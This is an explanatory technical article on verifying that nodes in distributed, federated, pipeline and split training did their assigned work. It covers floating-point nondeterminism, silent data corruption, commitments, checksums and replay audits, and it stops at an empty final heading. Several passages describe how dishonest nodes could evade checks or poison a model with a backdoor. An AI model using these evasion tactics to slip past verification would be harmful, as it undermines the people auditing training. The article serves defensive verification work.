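# Checking that the nodes in distributed, federated and split training did their assigned work

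## How training is divided among nodes, and what can go wrong

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. The largest language models require it because no single machine has enough memory to hold them or enough speed to train them in a reasonable time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a training run over the internet. One company usually owns all the machines in such a cluster and has to worry mainly about breakdowns. In other arrangements, the machines belong to different parties, such as volunteers on the internet, hospitals with patient records, or a firm that rents out computing power. Each party sends the others long lists of numbers, and a list computed honestly looks much like a made-up one.

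Redoing all the work would expose a false list, but it would also double the computation, so researchers have looked for checks that need less. A checker can replay a random sample of the work or give the same work to several machines. It can rely on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded, or ask for a cryptographic proof. It can also run statistical tests on the numbers themselves. How much each check can establish depends on how the parties divide the training and which kind of failure they are worried about.

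A *node* is a machine, or the party running it, that carries out part of the training. The *coordinator* assigns work to the nodes and combines their results. A *task* is the work the coordinator assigns to one node in one training step.

### One training step

A neural network is a long formula, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the network turns a batch of examples into predictions, layer by layer. The output of each layer, which becomes the input of the next, is an *activation*. The loss is a single number for how far the predictions lie from the right answers, or labels. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and yields the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Finally the update moves each weight a little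 way against its gradient:

w ← w − η·g

Here w is the weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and predicts w·x. Node A holds an example with x = 2 and label 10. The prediction is 6, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16, and the gradient is 2·(6 − 10)·2 = −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the weight moves to 3.16 and the prediction rises to 6.32, which is closer to 10. Training a real model repeats this for billions of weights over many thousands of steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early error affects every later step.

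### Four ways to divide the work

In **data parallelism** every node holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Suppose node B holds an example with x = 1 and label 4. Its gradient is 2·(3 − 4)·1 = −2. The coordinator averages −16 and −2 to −9, and all copies of the weight move to 3.09. In many clusters the nodes average the gradients among themselves, without a central party, in an exchange called all-reduce. Data parallelism is the easiest case to check, because a coordinator that handed out the examples and knows the weights has all it needs to recompute any task.

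In **federated averaging**, the nodes hold the training data instead of the coordinator. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, so that users' photos and messages could stay on the device. In each round, the server (the coordinator) sends the current weights to a random selection of clients (the nodes). Each client makes E passes over its own data in batches of size B, applies the update rule after every batch, and returns its final weights. The server then averages the results, weighting client k by n_k/n, its share of all the examples. A client with 600 examples, five passes and batches of ten makes 5·600/10 = 300 updates before it reports. The server receives only the weights after the last update and sees none of the data used to compute them. It also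 has to trust the client's report of n_k, which determines how much that client's result counts. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their work.

The update itself can also reveal a user's data. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model that counts words, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

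**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model among nodes instead of the data. Each node holds a stage, which is a few consecutive layers. It receives activations from the previous stage, runs them through its layers and passes the result on. In the backward pass, it receives a gradient for the activations it sent out and returns a gradient for the activations it took in. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, a model of 8.6 billion parameters had seven stages, with several nodes working in parallel on each, and separate processes called trainers carried the activations between stages. Each node applied the gradients for its own weights without sending them to other nodes. Every 20 steps, the nodes of a stage averaged 5% of their weights to keep them from diverging. Comparing weight gradients across nodes, the natural check in data parallelism, is not possible here because the nodes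 don't share those gradients.

**Split learning** resembles a pipeline with two parties and is designed for privacy. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues proposed it in *Split learning for health* (2018) for hospitals that are not allowed to share records. A hospital runs its scans through the first few layers, up to a "cut layer", and sends the activations to a server. The server completes the forward pass, computes the loss and runs the backward pass down to the cut layer. It returns only the gradients at the cut, and the hospital finishes the backward pass on its own layers.

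In this version the client sends the labels to the server along with the activations. A U-shaped version leaves the last layers with the client too, so the client can keep the labels, but this doubles the communication. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider the U-shape essential for language models, because there the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a server that has the labels also has the text. Each side in split learning can have reason to distrust the other, because the server cannot tell whether the activations came from real scans, and the hospital cannot tell whether the gradients came from a real backward pass.

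| | A node receives | A node returns | Who sees what it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | weights and a share of the batch | a gradient for every weight | the coordinator, or the nodes that do the averaging |
| Federated averaging | weights only | new weights after many local updates | the server, unless secure aggregation hides single updates |
| Pipeline parallelism | activations from one side, activation gradients from the other | the same two kinds of number, for its neighbours | the neighbouring stages, or the process that carries data between them |
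| Split learning (client) | gradients at the cut; in the U-shape also activations | activations; also labels (two-part) or gradients (U-shape) | the server |

### Four failures

The first kind of failure is accidental. Large clusters break down often. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, most of them from GPU or memory faults. Those faults stopped the run, but a **faulty chip** can also return a wrong number without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated such events could affect its training every one to two weeks. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a latent defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long stress. A chip may well pass a test and fail later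 in use.

The loss curve is a poor way to detect these faults. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in 100,000 numbers at 1% of the steps while training two small language models. Many of the faults that caused the largest jumps in loss had effects that faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys (the numbers the model uses to calculate which words are relevant to one another) hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end.

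A **free-rider** skips the work and sends something plausible, to collect the payment or the finished model. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this in a pipeline with little computation, including sending a constant list of numbers, random values, or the node's own values from some steps earlier. In the one-weight example, a free-rider might send −9, the average from the previous step. That would do little harm in a single step, and would be hard to notice for the same reason.

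A **saboteur** tries to make the training fail. It may do all of its work and then flip the signs of the result, scale it or add noise to it. In one attack that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested, the false values stay within the normal spread of honest ones. Pipelines are especially vulnerable because a corrupted activation goes straight into another node's computation. The error may grow through several stages before anyone can detect it, and suspicion then falls on an honest node later in the pipeline.

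A **poisoner** wants the training to succeed but leave a flaw in the model. For example, it might train on doctored scans so that the finished model classifies any image with a certain mark as healthy. The flaw is useful to the attacker because the model can still do well on ordinary tests.

The literature uses the term *Byzantine node* for any node that may send anything at all, through malice or fault. Distinguishing faulty chips, free-riders, saboteurs and poisoners matters because it predicts how much effort goes into disguising bad results. A faulty chip makes no effort to disguise its errors. A free-rider has no reason to put more effort into disguise than the work it is avoiding would take, but saboteurs and poisoners may be willing to put in much more.

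### What a check can establish

An *execution check* tests whether a node carried out the declared computation on the declared inputs, not whether those inputs were falsified. Suppose node A changes its label from 10 to 2. The prediction is still 6, so the gradient becomes 2·(6 − 2)·2 = +16. Anyone who reruns the computation on the declared example will also get +16. The check rightly passes because the arithmetic is correct, but the weight moves the wrong way.

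How serious this gap is depends on who supplied the data. A coordinator that handed out an example will notice if the declared label differs from the one it assigned. In federated or split learning, the client supplies the data, and there may be no other copy to compare it with. Even a coordinator's own data may contain text or images that someone planted before training began, and executing the training correctly does not remove them.

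A *statistical test* checks whether the returned numbers resemble those of other nodes or earlier steps. It might well flag the +16, since the other gradients are negative. But a hospital with unusual patients could send +16 in good faith, and a free-rider's copied −9 would pass. Such a test can limit or flag odd updates but cannot show how a node produced them.

Across more than 75 attack set-ups, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that their test caught strong attacks more often than weak ones, and that the attacks it missed raised the loss only slightly. This is reassuring for someone who fears sabotage, but much less so for someone who pays nodes by the task or who fears poisoning, since a poisoner has good reason to leave the loss unchanged.

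### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most execution checks examine a node's work after it is done, so the node must not be able to change its records once it knows which ones the checker wants. Checkers can guard against this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. It turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

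A node makes a *commitment* to a record by sending the record's hash, which fixes the record without revealing it. When the node later reveals the record, the checker hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the record could take only a few values, the checker could hash each one and learn the record early, so the node combines the record with a random number before hashing and later reveals both.

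A *Merkle tree* lets a node commit to many records with one hash. Suppose a node has four records, r1 to r4, one for each of four training steps. It hashes each record to get h1 to h4, then hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 to get h34. Finally, it hashes h12 and h34 to get the root, and sends only the root to the coordinator. If the coordinator later asks for step 3, the node sends r3, h4 and h12. The coordinator computes h3 from r3, then h34, then the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. If the node has altered r3 since sending the root, the two differ. The work grows slowly with the number of records. For 10,000 records, the node sends 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, along with the requested record.

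A commitment fixes what a node claims to have computed, but doesn't show that the claim is true. A free-rider can commit to 10,000 invented gradients and still produce a valid hash tree, so someone has to recompute a step to detect this. Hashes can show that two results are identical but not that they are close, because a difference in the last digit of one number changes the whole hash.

### Who needs such checks

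Open training runs have the most immediate need for these checks. The run in Avraham and colleagues' report lasted 40 days and drew 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs on home connections. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that another run, Covenant 72B, trained a model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with some 20 peers and no list of approved participants. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a node has joined, the operator has no privileged channel to confirm that it is doing its work. When a node joins, their system checks that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. The system also keeps the first and last stages, and the averaging, on the operator's own machines.

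Hospitals that train a model together have fewer checking methods to choose from, since the law may forbid them to share the inputs that a replay would need. Customers who outsource training want to know that they got the computation they paid for. Gensyn, which runs a network of GPUs owned by other people, gives this in *Verde Verification System In Production* as a reason for its own checking system.

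States might need checks too. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports outside experts' view that the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, because no company can credibly slow down alone.

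*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sketches how rival states could check each other's AI computations. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash the traffic, and only the hashes go to the other state, which later picks some at random. The data centre must then feed the original data into a sealed environment on its own premises, where equipment from both sides reruns the computation and releases little more than a verdict. The sample can be small because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid being caught even once. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the probability of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

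Under an agreement to limit training, a state needs to know that no undeclared work took place, as well as that the declared work did. Customers and other users can mostly ignore undeclared work. Checking every declared task perfectly would not reveal a second training run in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes to account for all large-scale use of AI computing power, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats locating the chips as a goal in its own right. All of this work is still limited to proposals and prototypes. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers in May, lists evidence about training, as opposed to finished models in use, among the directions for future research.

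### A running example

Overhead and error rates are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose 100 nodes train a model for 10,000 steps, with one task per node per step. That makes 1,000,000 tasks, and recomputing them all would mean running another 1,000,000. Five of the nodes are dishonest, and they are assigned 50,000 of the tasks. If they fake everything, one result in 20 is false. If they are careful and fake only one task in 100, there are 500 false results, or one in 2,000. The basic version uses data parallelism, with a coordinator that hands out the examples. In the federated version, the nodes are clients with private data and each step is one round. In the pipeline version, the 100 nodes form ten stages of ten.

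Any check can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* lets a false result through, and a *false rejection* turns an honest one away. False rejections can be as harmful as false acceptances, especially when few results are false. If a test catches every false result but wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones, it raises 50,000 correct alarms and 9,500 wrong ones against nodes that fake everything, which a coordinator could tolerate. Against the careful nodes, it raises 500 correct alarms and 9,995 wrong ones, so about 19 in 20 alarms are wrong. Each honest node would receive around 100 wrong alarms over the run, and a coordinator that expelled nodes at the first alarm would soon have none left.

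The stakes are higher between states. Cankaya observes that a mismatch does not show its own cause, which may be cheating, a random bit flip or a bug in the checking software. A state that treated every mismatch as a violation would wreck the agreement, while one that ignored them all would invite cheating. The lowest achievable rate of false rejections depends largely on how much two honest results for the same task can differ.

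## Why honest nodes return different numbers

Two honest nodes that start from the same weights and process the same examples will usually return slightly different gradients. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so a long sum depends on the order in which the machine adds its terms, and different machines use different orders. A checker that requires identical results will reject honest work unless the nodes all do the arithmetic in the same way.

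### One sum, two totals

A floating-point number is stored in binary in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. FP32, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Large models mostly train in 16-bit formats, which are faster and less precise. FP16 keeps 11 binary digits. BF16 keeps 8, which is less than three decimal digits, but covers the same range as FP32.

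*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which correct FP16 arithmetic produces different sums of 65504, −65504 and 1, depending on the order of addition. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first should give −65503, but FP16 can only represent numbers 32 apart in that range. The result rounds back to −65504, and adding 65504 gives 0.

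### How the differences arise

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands. A GPU splits the sum among parallel threads and then combines their partial sums. In some *kernels* (the GPU's routines for single operations), each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run on the same machine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model, names these "atomic" additions as a frequent cause of differences in training, mainly in the backward pass.

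Atomic adds are rare in the forward pass. The main cause of differences there is the batch size, the number of examples the GPU processes together, according to a Thinking Machines Lab post that Willison quotes. Libraries switch kernels or split sums differently when the batch size changes. *Detent* (2026) notes that even the choice of all-reduce algorithm depends on the number of bytes sent.

Different GPU models usually run different kernels. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search returned the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. They also multiplied identical FP32 matrices with NVIDIA's library, and none of the seven shapes they tried gave the same bits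 on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs' results differed, 88–99% of the entries were different, though by at most five millionths of the size of the output.

Nodes can also return different numbers because their GPUs have different circuits. Recent NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices in special units called tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic NVIDIA does not document. Badash and colleagues worked it out by feeding in chosen numbers. On the Ampere generation (which includes the A100), a tensor core adds the first eight of 16 products and then the other eight. On the newer Hopper generation (which includes the H100), it adds all 16 at once, lining them up with the largest and cutting off the digits that no longer fit. Suppose 65504 and −65504 are among the first eight products, 0.0001 is among the last eight, and the rest are zero. Ampere cancels the large numbers before adding 0.0001, so 0.0001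 remains in the total, while Hopper cuts it off when lining it up with 65504 and returns 0.

Programmers can also *fuse* several operations into one kernel to save trips to memory. Suppose one operation yields 257 and the next subtracts 256. A fused kernel can keep the 257 at full precision and return 1. Separate kernels that store the intermediate result in BF16 return 0, because BF16 rounds 257 to 256. Mixed-precision training has many such rounding points, because it stores many numbers in 16 bits but adds them in 32.

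### How the differences grow

Small differences build up from one training step to the next. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on three types of GPU, with the same software, data order and random seed. Runs on the same type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on.

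The finished models can still be equally good. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and that the training losses differed by no more than 0.3%. Similar losses and different final weights are therefore both weak evidence of whether two nodes did the same computation. A checker can get better evidence by starting from a node's own recorded weights and comparing results after one or a few steps, before the differences grow.

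Some apparent hardware differences come from differences in the input. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to diverge between GPUs for that reason alone. The declared computation has to specify such details, along with every random number the training uses.

### Fixing the order of operations

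The most direct remedy is to make every node add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps for this purpose, as part of a protocol for settling disputes between nodes. Matrix multiplication uses three nested loops, over the rows, the columns and the terms of each sum. RepOps runs the row and column loops in parallel, because separate entries do not affect one another, and runs the loop over terms in sequence. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine. Honest nodes with different GPUs then return the same bits, so a checker can compare two results by their 32-byte hashes.

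The table gives the extra training time that Arun and colleagues measured, relative to ordinary FP32 training. The last row is for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices.

| Model | T4 GPU | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 258% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | 374% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion), LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 126% |

On the A100, the small model slows down the most, partly because small matrices leave more of the GPU idle when part of the work has to run in sequence. On the T4, which has less memory and moves data more slowly, the 1-billion-parameter Llama slows down more than DistilBERT, and Arun and colleagues attribute this to memory transfers. RepOps supports only one GPU per node and only FP32. Badash and colleagues put the speed advantage of tensor cores at a factor of ten or more for some calculations, so the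 slowdown compared with normal 16-bit training is probably larger than the table suggests.

The slowdown also applies to every task, including those that nobody checks, so exact agreement would add far more work than the check that relies on it. In the running example of 1,000,000 tasks, 67% extra time is equivalent to running 670,000 more tasks. Replaying 1% of the tasks would add only 10,000, or the equivalent of about 17,000 at RepOps's speed.

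*Batch-invariant* kernels have the narrower goal of keeping the result for one example from depending on the other examples in the batch. Most of the work on them concerns inference, the use of finished models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for the main summing operations with versions that split each sum the same way regardless of the batch. The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop when a single request required its whole batch to use such kernels.

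This overhead may not last. *DeepSeek-V4* reports kernels that are batch-invariant and deterministic in both training and inference, with minimal overhead. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains part of the method. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, and in the backward pass it gave each of the GPU's processors a separate buffer, then added the buffers in a fixed order. The second change matters for checking training because a weight's gradient is a sum over the batch.

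Batch invariance does not make different GPU models return identical results. Cooper and colleagues got identical results across GPU models for the linear layers of language models by avoiding tensor cores and using only instructions whose output a published standard specifies bit for bit. All seven of their test cases gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. They have done this only for inference, and operations such as attention still use the ordinary kernels.

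In Badash and colleagues' method, the checker does the extra work instead of the node. The node trains at full speed with its usual kernels, and the checker imitates the node's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. The imitation matched the real chips on all 100,000 random matrix products tested. However, it is too slow for anything but small samples, and the checker must know which GPU the node used. So far it covers only matrix multiplication, not a full training step.

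### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let each node add in its own order and remove the differences afterwards. The trainer computes in FP64, a 64-bit format, and rounds the output of each layer to FP32. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last digits of FP64, so rounding usually erases the difference. Rounding fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If the nodes were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds it to 3. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor reads the log and does the same.

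If the auditor copied every rounding direction from the trainer, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999. Both should round to 2, but the trainer rounds down to reach it, and the auditor would get 1 if it also rounded down. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest whole number, and otherwise writes "ignore".

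With this method, the final weights were identical for every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. At that rate, the logs for the running example would fill 20 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which numbers will need correcting. Coarser rounding removed the need for corrections in both tasks tested, but slowed training. Arun and colleagues object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

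The log also lets a dishonest trainer choose among several models. If it knows the auditor's GPU, it can find the numbers that lie close to a boundary and round each one up or down, which gives it 2ⁿ possible models for n such numbers. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger small, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings, and they differ less from one another than models trained on the same data in a different order. That seems right for backdoors, which would need much larger changes. But the auditor has to ignore the log wherever its own result is not close to a boundary, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could shift any number.

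### Accepting a tolerance

The remedy that adds the least work for nodes is to accept results that are close enough rather than identical, which lets honest nodes train at full speed. Someone first runs the same tasks honestly on different GPUs and sets the tolerance just above the differences. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this for gradients on ten GPUs. But hashes cannot show that two results are close, so a node has to send the numbers themselves. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, one 16-bit gradient takes up 17 gigabytes.

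If the tolerance is tight, such as within 1% of the right gradient, a free-rider generally has to do most of the work to pass the check, although it might save a little by computing in a less precise format or leaving out a few examples.

A poisoner can shift the model much further than honest rounding does, even with errors of the same size at each step. Honest rounding errors have no preferred direction, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, the errors of 10,000 steps add up to only about 100 times a single error, whereas a poisoner who pushes the same way at every step can reach 10,000 times a single error. Later training tends to undo a push that raises the loss, but a poisoner can look for a direction that doesn't raise it.

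The way the checker measures the difference also matters. Suppose a gradient has a million entries of size 1. Its length, the square root of the sum of the squares, is 1,000. A tolerance of 1% of that length is 10, which lets a cheat change a single entry from 1 to 11. A separate limit for each entry would prevent this, but with so many entries, a few honest ones will always differ by an unusually large amount, so the limit has to be looser or allow some exceptions.

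Loosening the tolerance to spare honest nodes gives free-riders and poisoners alike more room.

### When the chip is wrong

Silent data corruption also causes mismatches between honest nodes. Memory usually has error-correcting codes that catch flipped bits, but the circuits that do the arithmetic lack them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training language models, identifies these circuits as the main source of the corruption its checks caught.

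The published rates of silent corruption are of the same order of magnitude. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) recounts that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a detection system that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million. At that rate, a cluster the size of Meta's would have an incident about every five days.

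The running example is much smaller. If each node is a single GPU and each step takes a minute, the run uses about 17,000 GPU-hours, and the chance of at least one incident is below 1%. Undetected incidents would raise that figure, and home computers may be less reliable than data centres. Even so, a node that keeps returning wrong results in such a run is more likely to be dishonest or badly configured than to have a defective chip, though a defective chip would be an ordinary explanation in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs.

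*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* provides the best evidence on the effects of faulty hardware. It took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and ran each alongside a healthy one. The software fixed the order of operations, so any difference had to come from the fault. The errors came in bursts, and they varied widely between machines. In the forward pass of the attention layers, the worst machine got nearly 3% of the numbers wrong, while several others got fewer than one in 100 million wrong.

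The resulting errors in the gradient were small, at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. On eight of the 15 machines the error stayed below 1% in every step, so a checker with a tolerance of 1% would have accepted everything those eight returned.

Small errors could still change the model. During pre-training (the long first phase of training on general text), the loss curves on the faulty machines matched those on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most machines, though error rates differed widely. The researchers conclude that a fault mainly moves training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate. Most of the models they fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy ones. But on one question-answering task, the loss on one faulty machine jumped shortly before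 the end of training, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

Faults like these can disappear under examination. Close monitoring slowed the machines and made errors rarer. One machine that seldom erred under close monitoring produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers monitored it less. A coordinator that asks a suspect node to repeat a task may well get the right answer the second time.

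### Checksums for matrix products

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in training, and checking its result takes little arithmetic. Suppose a chip multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The columns of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72). The columns of C must add up to the same two numbers, and they do. If a fault turns the 43 into 45, the first column adds up to 64 instead of 62. The same test on the rows shows that the error is in the second row, so the checker knows which entry is wrong and that it is too large by 2.

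For matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the column test needs only about one two-thousandth of the arithmetic of the multiplication itself. But it gives a clear result only when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the entries of C lie between 1 and 2 and the chip stores them in BF16. Each entry then has a rounding error of up to 0.004, and the errors in a column of 4,096 entries typically add up to about 0.14. A fault that changes one entry from 1.5 to 1.6 changes the column's sum by less than that, so the test would miss it. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) identifies this as one obstacle to using checksums in training. Another is that most of the multiplications run inside vendors' closed libraries, which nobody else can modify. The researchers with the 15 faulty machines tried checksums, but the test did not detect the faults reliably.

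Plain checksums are also designed for accidental errors. A cheating node can add 2 to two entries of a matrix and subtract 2 from two others, chosen so that every row and column still has the right sum. A checker can guard against this by multiplying the rows or columns by random weights before adding them, provided it draws the weights after the node has committed to its result. The checker still needs a tolerance for rounding.

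Other defences redo part of the work. Xia and colleagues repeat only the calculation of the queries and keys, where faults did the most lasting damage in their tests, and watch the rest for unusual jumps in size. This added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recompute the latest step when they detect a suspicious weight update. That limits serious damage but misses errors that leave the loss unchanged. To catch those, the researchers with the faulty machines suggest keeping one spare node that repeats the work of a different node at each step and compares the gradients. With 100 nodes, that would add 1% to the computation and check each node about once every 100 steps.

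## Replaying a random sample of training steps

A spare node that repeats a different node's work at each step will eventually find a chip that keeps making errors. Dishonest nodes are harder to catch because they can work honestly whenever they expect a check. In an audit by replay, the node therefore commits to its results before the auditor randomly picks which ones to replay.

### How an audit works

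The parties first agree on everything that determines the result of a training step, including the starting weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the seeds for any random numbers. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The node trains. It saves its weights at regular points, called checkpoints, and keeps a list of the batches it used.
2. It arranges these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root to the auditor.
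3. The auditor draws some training steps at random and asks for their records.
4. The node sends the records, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The auditor loads the weights from before each chosen step, runs the step on the declared batch, and checks that the result matches the node's within the tolerance.

A customer who hands a whole training run to a cloud provider needs all of this. Data parallelism allows a shorter procedure, because the coordinator receives each gradient as soon as the node finishes it, and the node cannot change it afterwards. The coordinator can choose tasks as the gradients arrive and replay them with the current weights, which it already has. In the running example, replaying 3% of the tasks means three replays per step, so three extra machines could keep up with the 100 nodes.

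In both versions the auditor needs the node's inputs. Private data therefore rule out replay, unless it runs inside hardware that both sides trust.

### The chance of detection

Suppose a node fakes k of its n tasks, the auditor replays m of them, and a replay always exposes a fake. Each replay lands on an honest task with a probability of about 1 − k/n, so the chance that at least one replay lands on a fake is about

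1 − (1 − k/n)^m

In the running example, a careful node fakes 100 of its 10,000 tasks. If the auditor replays 300 of the 10,000 at random, the chance of missing every fake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the audit catches the node about 95% of the time. If the node fakes a single task, the same audit catches it only 3% of the time.

| Tasks faked, out of 10,000 | 30 replays | 300 replays | 3,000 replays |
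|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% | 97% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For a 95% chance of catching a node, the auditor needs about 3/f replays, where f is the fraction of tasks the node fakes. For a given f, the length of the run makes no difference, so 300 replays are enough if a node fakes 1% of a million tasks. If it fakes only 100 of the million, the auditor needs about 30,000. Sampling is thus much better at catching free-riders, who have to fake many tasks to save much work, than poisoners, who may need to fake only a few.

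Replaying 300 tasks for each of the 100 nodes adds 30,000 tasks, or 3% of the original work. If the five dishonest nodes fake everything, the first replay of each node's work exposes it. If they fake one task in 100, the chance of catching all five is a little under 80%. Even if all five are caught, the auditor will have replayed only about 15 of the 500 false results, and the others may already have affected the model. Expelling nodes during the run limits the damage. If the coordinator replays 3% of the tasks as they arrive, a dishonest node submits about 30 false results, on average, before a replay catches one. To undo those, the coordinator would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there.

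The protocol must also stop the node from manipulating the random draw. If it computes the draw from the node's commitment alone, everyone can confirm that the auditor didn't rig the draw, but the node can change an irrelevant digit in its records, compute the new root, and see which steps the auditor would draw. If a draw has a 5% chance of missing the node's cheating, the node would need only about 20 attempts to find one that does, and each attempt takes almost no work. Su and colleagues prevent this by combining the commitment with a random value that becomes public only after the node has posted the commitment.

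### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of audit to machine learning, to settle disputes about who had trained a model and to let a model's owner check the work of untrusted machines. The trainer logs its intermediate weights, the batches and the training settings, so a verifier can replay any step. A thief who has only the finished model would need to fabricate a plausible training log. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training.

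*Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) summarises several shortcuts that reduce the storage and computation needed for verification. The trainer saves only every k-th checkpoint. The verifier can replay just the one or two largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and the forgeries tested contained a large jump. The paper sets the tolerance at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently with the same settings.

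Later work showed that attackers could forge such proofs. The distance between independently trained models is a poor measure of how far two honest replays of the same step differ. If the tolerance is much larger than the honest differences, a forger can exploit the gap at every step. If the rule for choosing which steps to check is published, a forger also knows where to be careful. Drawing the steps at random avoids this. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, respond by having the protocol assign the random seeds, so that an honest step has only one correct result apart from rounding and the tolerance can be very small.

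### Comparing gradient profiles

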